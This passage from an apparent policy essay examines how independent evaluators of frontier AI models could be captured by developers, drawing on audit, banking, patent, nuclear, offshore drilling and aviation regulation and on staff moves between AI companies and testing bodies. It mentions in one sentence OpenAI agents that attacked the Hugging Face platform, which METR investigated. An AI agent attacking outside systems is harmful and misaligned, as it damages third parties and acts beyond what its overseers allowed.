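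Fees may also have made state examiners more lenient. State departments charge banks fees that rise with the bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards banks one standard deviation larger. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily move to another regulator, so the study can't isolate the effect of the fee.

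State regulators objected that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to a press article reposted on the web page *Sumit Agarwal*. That is a fair reason to be careful about the authors' view of which examiners were right, but it doesn't explain the gap well, because the authors didn't set the examination schedule or give the ratings.

Assigning inspectors to AI companies would stop the companies from choosing their own, but it would not remove the inspectors' other loyalties. State bank examiners were assigned by rotation, yet they still worked for a state that would suffer if a local bank closed. This conflict weakens supervision, though it is capture only if the banks brought it about. Alternating a strict inspector with a lenient one also undermines the strict one's work. State and federal supervisors had overseen these banks together before the rotation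 began. Once they started to alternate, the banks' ratings became more favourable than those of similar banks outside the scheme.

### Customers who shop for a pass

In vehicle emissions testing, the driver chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The study is observational, so garages in crowded markets may differ in other ways, but the loss of these customers is consistent with drivers looking for a pass.

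The paper on garage inspections argues that the problem gets worse when rules restrict price competition. If all garages must charge the same, a lenient test is one of the few ways a garage can attract customers. Gujarat combined its flat fee with random assignment, so auditors couldn't win business by being lenient. A law that copied the flat fee but let developers choose their evaluators could encourage more leniency than one that left fees unregulated.

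Stricter standards don't necessarily help. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. A government that lowered its risk threshold for AI models could see the same result if evaluators wanted to keep their customers.

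### Licensed evaluators for AI

The case for private evaluators starts from the government's lack of skill. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures can't turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving the standards to industry lets private companies make value choices that belong to elected governments. They propose that government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require companies to buy the services of one of them. Government would audit the regulators against those outcomes. Competition would encourage the regulators to build better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. Clark works at Anthropic, which such rules might cover.

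Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that accept oversight by a government-authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Since developers could also stay out of the scheme, each body would compete with the option of no oversight.

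Both proposals rely on competition to improve the evaluators. Competition might do this if developers want an evaluator who finds flaws before criminals do, or whose approval impresses a sceptical customer. But a developer racing to launch a model has a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator on the list. Evaluators may also face more pressure than the auditors in Gujarat did. An audit team with 15 plants would lose about 7% of its work if one client left, while an AI evaluator with four equal clients would lose 25%.

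Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to audit the evaluators. The Gujarat results show that these audits would have to include rerunning some of the tests. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certificate, but it thought the reports unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality. If the government only read the evaluator's paperwork, it would repeat that mistake.

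The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules would bar evaluators that are not independent of the AI industry, such as one owned by a developer. But developers would still retain and pay their evaluators, so an evaluator with no other ties to the industry could still depend on a developer for its income. In a yearly review of the evaluator market, the government could look for signs of shopping, such as developers dropping evaluators after bad reports. It would find them only if evaluators had to tell it when they lost a client and what they had last said about that client's models.

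Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's proposal that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access to models. Publication is a useful addition because outsiders could compare an evaluator's judgement with what later happened. But if industry helps set the standards, developers would have a say in who qualifies to evaluate them.

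The summary doesn't specify who would match evaluators with developers, which matters a great deal. The scheme would share much of the Gujarat reform's design if a public body rated evaluators on their accuracy and assigned them, but it would be more like vehicle testing if developers picked from an approved list.

| Scheme | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Check on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
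| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | Certificate that the regulator could withdraw |
| Gujarat after the reform | Random assignment | Central pool | Repeat of 20% of readings, with pay tied to accuracy in the second year |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer | The developer | Proof of independence; loss of licence if it lapses |
| Hadfield and Clark | The regulated company | The regulated company | Government audit against set outcomes |
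| *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | The developer, which can also stay out | The developer, by implication | Government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom |
| Anthropic's summary | Not settled | Not settled; governments and industry ensure funding | Qualification standards and a published review |

Congress could keep private evaluators without making them the developers' contractors. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public office would assign the evaluators and pay them from it. Evaluators could still compete, because the office could give more work to those whose results proved reliable. However, developers could no longer choose an evaluator who understood their systems, and the office could become a target for lobbying.

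### How far the results carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and few people can evaluate their models. If three evaluators serve four developers, random assignment will soon send an evaluator back to a company it has already tested. Switching every year would also waste time, since each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would suit AI, though they give the evaluator and developer more time to grow close.

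Random checks also work less well when there are few audits. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat team with 15 plants has a 96% chance of at least one check in a year, while an evaluator who tests three AI models has a 49% chance. The government could afford to check all three audits instead, if it can find someone to do it. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges, which had the skills and equipment and did not themselves audit the plants in the study. In AI, the likely back-checker is either a public testing body such as UK AISI or a rival evaluator, and two rivals who regularly check each other may become lenient.

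The stakes were also much smaller. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat paid the best auditors 17,500 rupees (about $350) more than the worst, which is tiny beside the cost of a delayed AI release. The experiment is therefore better evidence about auditors who routinely shade results to keep a customer than about auditors under that much financial pressure. Even on routine shading, it covers only two years, and its authors warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

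The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI testing is in what the inspectors measure. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat sampled the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology, so a large and repeated gap between their readings was evidence of false reporting. But two honest evaluators of an AI model can get very different results if one is more skilled or puts in more effort. If an evaluator reports that a model can't break into a network and a back-checker then gets it to do so, the evaluator may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled.

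Some parts of an evaluation are easier to check. A back-checker could rerun the same tasks with the same tools and confirm from the logs how many attempts the evaluator made. These checks would catch invented or incomplete tests, but not a poor choice of tasks.

Governments could also give evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether they find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a developer or public laboratory would have to train the model and keep the evaluators from recognising it. The test would measure evaluators' skill as much as their honesty, and a government that pays for evaluations needs both.

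None of these checks covers the final judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the evaluators. That judgement resembles the rating of a bank's management, on which state and federal examiners differed most. Even if back-checks made test scores harder to falsify, a lenient evaluator could report accurate scores and still find the risk acceptable.

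## Staff who move between AI companies and testing bodies

A developer that cannot choose or pay its evaluator can still hire that person later, and unlike a bribe, a job offer is usually legal. Many evaluators have also moved from developers to testing bodies.

### Who has moved

| Person | Before | Role in testing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | US institute from 2024, as head of AI safety and later senior technical adviser | Board of OpenAI's foundation, September 2026, while remaining a CAISI adviser |
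| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | First director of the US institute, February 2024 to February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI | Chosen to direct CAISI, April 2026; out within days | Not known |
| Jade Leung | Governance and policy roles at OpenAI, 2021–2023 | Chief technology officer of UK AISI, October 2023 to September 2026 | Vice-chair of UK AISI; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
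| Geoffrey Irving | Led teams at OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, of UK AISI from April 2024 | Starting a nonprofit research organisation; advises UK AISI |
| Matt Clifford | Investor and adviser to the prime minister | Vice-chair of UK AISI's advisory board, as of July 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |

Christiano has moved between companies and government most often. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human interests. According to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), he also belonged to Anthropic's oversight body and left it when he joined the US institute in 2024. There he designed and ran government tests of the leading companies' models. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that he would join the board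 of the foundation that controls the company, as well as the board committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

Press accounts of the appointment differ from the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official had joined the boards of both the company and the foundation, and Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI. According to the foundation, he is a voting director only at the foundation, a non-voting observer on the company's board, and still a senior technical adviser at CAISI.

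Kelly's move is the clearest case of a senior official leaving for a developer. She came to the institute from the White House, TIME reported when the Biden administration appointed her. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that as director she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she gave Anthropic easier terms than OpenAI, and as an administrator she didn't grade models herself. But she negotiated with a company that later employed her, and outsiders can't compare the full terms of the two agreements.

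Transformer reported that Burns spent four days at CAISI, too short a time to affect a test. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that he was asked to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose someone else. The episode shows that a past job at a particular developer can disqualify a candidate regardless of his record.

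The people who led CAISI after Burns came from outside the AI companies, but this hasn't given it stability. Chris Fall had worked at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, although a department official told Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that the appointment had always been interim. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), then became acting director while also running the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head in November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported.

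UK AISI has taken its technical leaders from developers and its recent directors from government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until August 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned to it. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes his successor, Henry de Zoete, as a long-standing government adviser on AI who had also founded a technology start-up. Leung and Irving, who built up the technical work, both came from developers, and neither has returned to one. Leung left her full-time posts at UK AISI and in the prime minister's office at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

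The table is far from complete. It includes only people prominent enough to have an official biography or a news story, and journalists are more likely to cover a move to OpenAI than a move to a university. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and says they come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, but it gives no breakdown. AISI also credits Irving and research director Chris Summerfield jointly with leading teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, which leaves Summerfield's own history unclear. The EU AI Office has no entry. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, came from within the European Commission, but much less is public about its technical staff. The table therefore shows that people move in both directions, but not what share of staff do.

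Staff also move between AI companies and private evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR told her that it takes no money from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after its investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives still think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top companies. Licensing private evaluators would therefore move the staffing problem to new employers without solving it.

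### The pay gap

Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI for the UK government, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Salary figures from 2025 give a rough idea of the size of such cuts. UK AISI advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic advertised research posts starting at about $315,000, excluding any shares in the company. The ceiling on ordinary US federal salaries was $195,200, about 62% of Anthropic's starting figure.

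In the suppression example from the theory section, an invented tester would stay silent for $700,000. With that gap of roughly $120,000 a year, a job at a developer would pay him that much extra in just under six years, not counting shares. The job would also be an unusually cheap reward for the developer to offer, because a developer that hires a good evaluator gets a good employee for its money, whereas Laffont and Tirole assumed that covert payments are wasteful. If the developer would have wanted to hire him anyway, the favour costs it next to nothing.

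Somebody who accepts a 40% pay cut to test models probably cares about more than money. Leung told TIME that she wanted a public-interest body to make decisions about how AI is governed. The pay gap may therefore select people who are hard to sway with money, while also making a job offer from an AI company more lucrative. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### What the rules require

Conflict-of-interest rules in all three jurisdictions restrict what officials may do while they have a conflict and whom they may lobby after they leave office, but they rarely forbid people from moving between AI companies and testing bodies.

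In the United States, Section 208 of the criminal code bars federal employees from working on a matter that would affect their finances, or those of an organisation where they serve as a director or are negotiating for a job. Ethics regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies involved in a matter. They also generally bar new recruits from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises an exception. Section 207 bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for one year after they leave, and permanently bars all former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on. These rules would still allow an evaluator to test an OpenAI model, apply for a job at OpenAI the next week, stop working on its models during the negotiations, and start there the day after leaving CAISI.

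British civil servants need permission for some jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying. The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to declare any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their former institution can forbid a job that is related to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. The AI Act is stricter about the outside experts the AI Office appoints to evaluate models, who must be independent of any provider.

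The American rules on shares in effect require officials to sell or stand aside. Standing aside works in a large department, where an official with shares in one company can be given other companies' files. In a testing body that deals with four or five developers, an evaluator with a large holding in one of them also gains when a rival's model fails a test. The evaluator would have to stay out of nearly all the work, so in practice must sell. A ban on holding shares in any frontier developer would be clearer and would cost little beyond administration, though recruits from developers may own shares that they aren't allowed to sell quickly.

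Senior outsiders sometimes agree to individual conflict-of-interest terms. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of UK AISI, he arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, a developer of image-generating models. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The government published these terms. The registers of interests listed by DSIT (2024), the department that then housed UK AISI, cover board members and direct ministerial appointees, but not the researchers who run the tests and decide whether to investigate an odd result further.

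The OpenAI Foundation states that Christiano will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Excluding him from all evaluations makes sense, because the foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI and would gain from a bad result for Anthropic. But it also prevents one of the government's most experienced evaluators from evaluating models. The announcement doesn't make clear whether he could help write standards that apply to every developer, including OpenAI, such as one for how much effort testers must put into attacking a model.

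Some conflicts of interest are too broad to manage through recusal. Matt Clifford chaired the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, including a good deal of AI research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) also lists him as vice-chair of UK AISI's external advisory board. In September 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had reviewed and cleared the arrangement. But in the House of Commons' letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the AI minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford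 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he resigned from ARIA three days later so that his new role would not become a distraction. Onwurah's public objection had more effect than the official review, but a less prominent appointee might not have drawn one.

AI companies have also recruited former officials who had no part in testing. Financial News lists Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in July 2026 and whose scheme for private evaluators is described in the previous section. Anthropic has appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Such hires may help a company shape legislation, but they are weak evidence about whether an evaluator would skew a test, because that depends on how people behave when they are testing a possible employer's work.

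### Leniency to win a job, or toughness to show skill

Economists have two rival accounts of how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. In one, regulators go easy on the firms that might hire them, as a favour or to avoid making enemies. In the other, the prospect makes them tougher, because firms pay for people who know the rules and have shown they can find violations. Both accounts predict that regulators will leave for industry, so a list of moves like the one above can't show which is right. Researchers have to compare the decisions leavers made before they left with those of similar colleagues.

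In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied whether American patent examiners favor firms that later hire them. Examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later work for the firms that file applications. The patent office assigns applications within a technical field almost at random, so it is unlikely that the examiners a firm later hired had simply received its better inventions. Examiners granted patents to the firms that later hired them roughly 10 percentage points more often. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting.

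The examiners' leniency led the office to issue lower-quality patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the examiners recognised good work that others missed. Tabakovic and Wollmann described their results as "suggestive of regulatory capture".

Credit analysts provide similar evidence. They work for private agencies that rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with another agency's ratings of the same companies at the same time. The analysts' ratings became more favourable relative to the other agency's before they changed jobs. Real improvement at the companies should have raised both agencies' ratings, and general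 optimism would have also inflated the analysts' ratings of other companies, which did not happen.

By contrast, one study found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had generally enforced the law more aggressively if they went on to private law firms that defend clients against the SEC. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They did find some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

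The SEC result counts against the idea that people who leave for the other side have usually gone easy on it. It doesn't prove that ambition made the lawyers tougher, because able lawyers may win bigger cases and get better job offers without thinking about the offers beforehand.

*The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses published CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 American banking regulators. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, and more people joined the regulators then too. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should have left when enforcement was slack, so Lucca and colleagues found the pattern inconsistent with an exchange of favours. They preferred a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators gain from complicated rules because banks will pay for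 someone who understands them. However, the study compares flows of people across states and years, so it can't rule out favours by individual examiners. Its results fit the finding of Agarwal and colleagues that fewer examiners from lenient states went on to jobs in finance.

If the schooling explanation applied to AI, it would create a separate problem. Evaluators who expect to sell their knowledge of the testing regime have a reason to make it complicated, even if they are strict with every model. Developers with large compliance departments could handle that complexity better than developers with small ones.

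### Which pattern AI testers are likely to follow

The leniency appeared where the future employer was the party subject to the decision, or that party's agent, and where individual decisions attracted little attention. A patent granted too generously looks much like a deserved one. SEC lawyers, by contrast, worked on public cases against an opponent, and law firms hired them for their skill in contested cases, so a reputation for losing would have done little to help them get hired.

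AI evaluators do work that resembles both the SEC lawyer's and the bond rater's. Finding a way round a model's safeguards is like the SEC lawyer's job. Success is easy to demonstrate, and developers hire people who can do it, so an evaluator who wants a job at OpenAI has a strong incentive to break OpenAI's model in an impressive way. That may be part of why testers who came from developers have kept finding flaws in developers' products. Deciding how many more weeks to spend on an ambiguous result, or whether a risk is acceptable, is closer to rating a bond. Each decision will look reasonable even if an evaluator resolves ten such doubts in a company's favour.

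The studies therefore suggest that a testing body should worry more about how its staff describe what they find than about whether they miss vulnerabilities on purpose. It could have one group attack the model and another group, whose members have no plans to work for a developer, judge what the results mean.

Patent examiners and credit analysts are an imperfect comparison. They had many possible employers, while an AI evaluator who wants to work at the frontier has only a few. The credit analysts favoured one future employer, but AI evaluators who don't know which developer will hire them might go easy on every developer, as the patent examiners did with prospective employers. A bias as large as the examiners' would also be almost impossible to detect. Suppose most evaluators find a risk acceptable in 70% of cases and those who later join developers do so in 80%. A researcher would need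 about 290 decisions from each group to detect the difference reliably, and a body that judged 30 models a year would need almost 20 years to produce all 580.

None of the four studies deals directly with people who arrive from industry, as Leung, Irving and Burns did. Any bias these people have would come more from habits of thought formed in industry than from hope of a future job there. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gives a rare first-hand account of such habits. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the technical safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, and that he was setting it aside to advise on policy. He now calls that a bad judgement, made with his "AI lab blinders on". He thinks safety teams inside companies follow a narrow set of strategies, partly because of cultural preferences and groupthink.

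This is close to what Kwak meant by cultural capture, described by someone who believes he had the outlook and lost it. It shows that a new recruit can bring a developer's assumptions into a public institute without noticing, and that working there can change his mind. However, it is one man's recollection, and an evaluator who was still unaware of his assumptions could not have written it.

### Can testing bodies do without industry's people?

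AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This view serves the companies' interests, but it has some merit. The people with the most practice at drawing out a model's full ability have often worked at the companies that build such models. UK AISI, whose technical leaders came from OpenAI and DeepMind, found flaws that the developers then acknowledged. A fully independent body staffed by generalists might have missed those flaws and cleared the same models.

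Irving accepts that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs large-scale training or full access to a model's internals, but he thinks there is far more room for independent work than he had supposed. Governments can train cyber specialists, biologists and statisticians who have never worked for a developer, and UK AISI already recruits from universities and nonprofits. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. This suggests that the shortage of qualified staff is real for a few senior technical posts, but it is a weaker reason to staff a whole institution from the industry it tests and does not justify letting recruits keep their shares.

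A long cooling-off period would make the shortage worse. Take an evaluator who earns the 2025 federal maximum of $195,200 and plans to leave after two years for a $315,000 job at a developer. If a rule made him wait a year, and he worked elsewhere at his old salary in the meantime, he would lose about $120,000. Spread over his two years of service, that is like cutting his government pay by 31%, or by 61% if the wait were two years. Counting the company shares he would miss out on would raise both figures, and after two years away he might know little about current models.

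| Rule on joining a developer | Cost to the evaluator | Equivalent cut in government pay over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | None | None |
| One year, working elsewhere at $195,200 | About $120,000 | 31% |
| Two years, working elsewhere at $195,200 | About $240,000 | 61% |
| One year, unpaid and without other work | $315,000 | 81% |

The government could pay departing evaluators to wait before joining a developer. If five evaluators left CAISI each year and it paid each of them the maximum salary for a further year, the bill would be $976,000, or about 6.5% of its $15 million budget. CAISI could afford this, but the expense would strain its tight budget. Payment wouldn't help with the loss of current knowledge, and it wouldn't stop a developer from promising a job to an evaluator who was willing to wait 12 months for it.

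A narrower ban could cover only the developers whose models an evaluator had tested, but most evaluators at a small institute will have tested every developer's models. The institute could assign each evaluator to one developer so that evaluators could later join the others. Each evaluator would then spend all their time with one company's engineers, which is how cultural capture begins. A ban would also weaken the incentive that seems to have worked at the SEC, because evaluators who can't join a developer gain less from impressing one.

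Measures aimed at individual decisions would deter fewer recruits. Testing bodies could require staff to report immediately any approach from a developer about a job, even an informal one, and take them off that company's models for several months whether or not the talks led to an offer. They could also publish the former employers of everyone who signs an evaluation, as Hogarth's interests are already public.

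They could also borrow a rule from credit ratings. When an analyst leaves for a company he rated, American law requires the agency to review the ratings he worked on during the previous year and correct any that the prospect of the job had influenced. For AI, a colleague would reopen the departed evaluator's ambiguous cases involving his new employer and repeat the important tests. The evaluator would lose nothing if his work was sound, and he could start his new job immediately. The review would come too late to stop the release of a model he had wrongly cleared, but it could still lead to a warning or new safeguards. Christiano's appointment would have prompted a routine review of CAISI's work on OpenAI, without any accusation against him. Only someone inside CAISI could do the review, because its assessments are unpublished.

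## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to police it

Even an evaluator who doesn't want to work for a developer works for an institution with its own goals. That institution has a dual mandate if the government tells it both to help the AI industry grow and to test the industry's products. A dual mandate makes capture easier to achieve and harder to detect, because officials with a duty to help an industry have a good reason to listen to it. It isn't capture in itself, because the instruction comes from the government, not the industry.

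### Why one goal tends to win

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard to build a reputation for ability. When officials have many tasks, outsiders learn less about their ability from any one result, so they have less reason to make an effort than officials with a narrow mission. *Too Many Things to Do* (Eric Biber, 2009) applies similar reasoning to American agencies and argues that an agency with two conflicting goals will tend to neglect the one that is harder to measure.

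An agency's work on safety is usually harder to judge than its work promoting the industry, because success in safety means that an accident didn't happen. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under careful oversight and 2% under lax oversight. Over a four-year term, a careful director has a 96% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a lax one has a 92% chance. Their superiors could hardly tell from the safety records which director was more careful, but they could easily see which had brought in more investment.

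### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from them. The same commissioners paid for reactor development and decided which plants could operate.

The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim safety criteria and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind those criteria.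 The AEC's development managers had meanwhile favoured research on a future type of reactor over safety research on the type that utilities were building.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC was not responsible for promoting nuclear power, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in the NRC. It also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had neglected the safety of those already running.

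### The Minerals Management Service

The law on offshore drilling required the Interior Department to make the seabed available for "expeditious and orderly development", subject to environmental safeguards. From 1982 the department gave nearly all of this work to one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed, collected the royalties, wrote the safety rules and inspected the rigs. In the years before 2010, MMS brought in roughly $10 billion or more a year, making it one of the government's largest sources of revenue other than taxes.

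Some of the failures were plain misconduct. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in a royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies. A 2010 report on an office in Louisiana described an inspector who examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 people and started an 87-day oil spill. The national commission on the disaster blamed mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it also found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had put revenue ahead of safety and had too few well-trained inspectors. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed, and MMS had no rule that required the test or explained how to do it.

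Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency broken up a month after the blowout. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety. The safety inspectors' managers no longer had an incentive to favor revenue, but in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

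### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

In 1958, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996 and killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote and made safety the highest priority. But the statute still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and the legislators who settled the final text wrote that they didn't mean to change how the agency was organised.

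The FAA also continued its long-standing practice of letting manufacturers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing had a unit of such employees, whom it paid and managed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, or 87%.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure the FAA's engineers understood the change, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault. The agency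 let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had concealed crucial information, that the FAA had delegated too much, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certification employees who responded reported undue pressure.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the delegation system sound in January 2020. The FAA's acting head had earlier told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Congress kept delegation, but it gave the FAA more say over who does the work and set penalties for managers who interfere with the people doing it.

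The FAA had therefore lost its promotional duty 22 years before the first crash, yet it still deferred to Boeing. It depended on Boeing's staff to know what was in the plane, and removing a word from its statute did not change this. An AI testing body whose only mission was safety would have the same weakness if it let developers run most of its tests.

### What three failures can't prove

People remember these agencies because they failed, which makes them a poor sample. If a tenth of 40 agencies with a dual mandate and a tenth of 10 agencies without one failed disastrously, a historian who looked only at the failures would find four dual-mandate agencies and one other. The historian might blame the mandate even though both groups failed at the same rate.

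The histories also include counterexamples. American airlines became far safer between 1958 and 1996, while the FAA was still promoting aviation. The NRC had no promotional duty when it failed at Three Mile Island. Each separation of the two roles also followed a scandal or disaster that brought new rules and closer attention, which might explain any later improvement.

The cases are better evidence of how a dual mandate does harm than of how often it does. At the AEC, development managers controlled money that safety researchers needed. At MMS, revenue was the result that superiors noticed. Both patterns fit Biber's account, and an outsider could look for either in an AI testing body.

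### What governments told the AI testers to do

The United States has given its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the most openly promotional instructions. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, which the title describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." He complained that governments had used regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," as quoted by CIO Dive. According to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which means advocating for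 the companies it tests.

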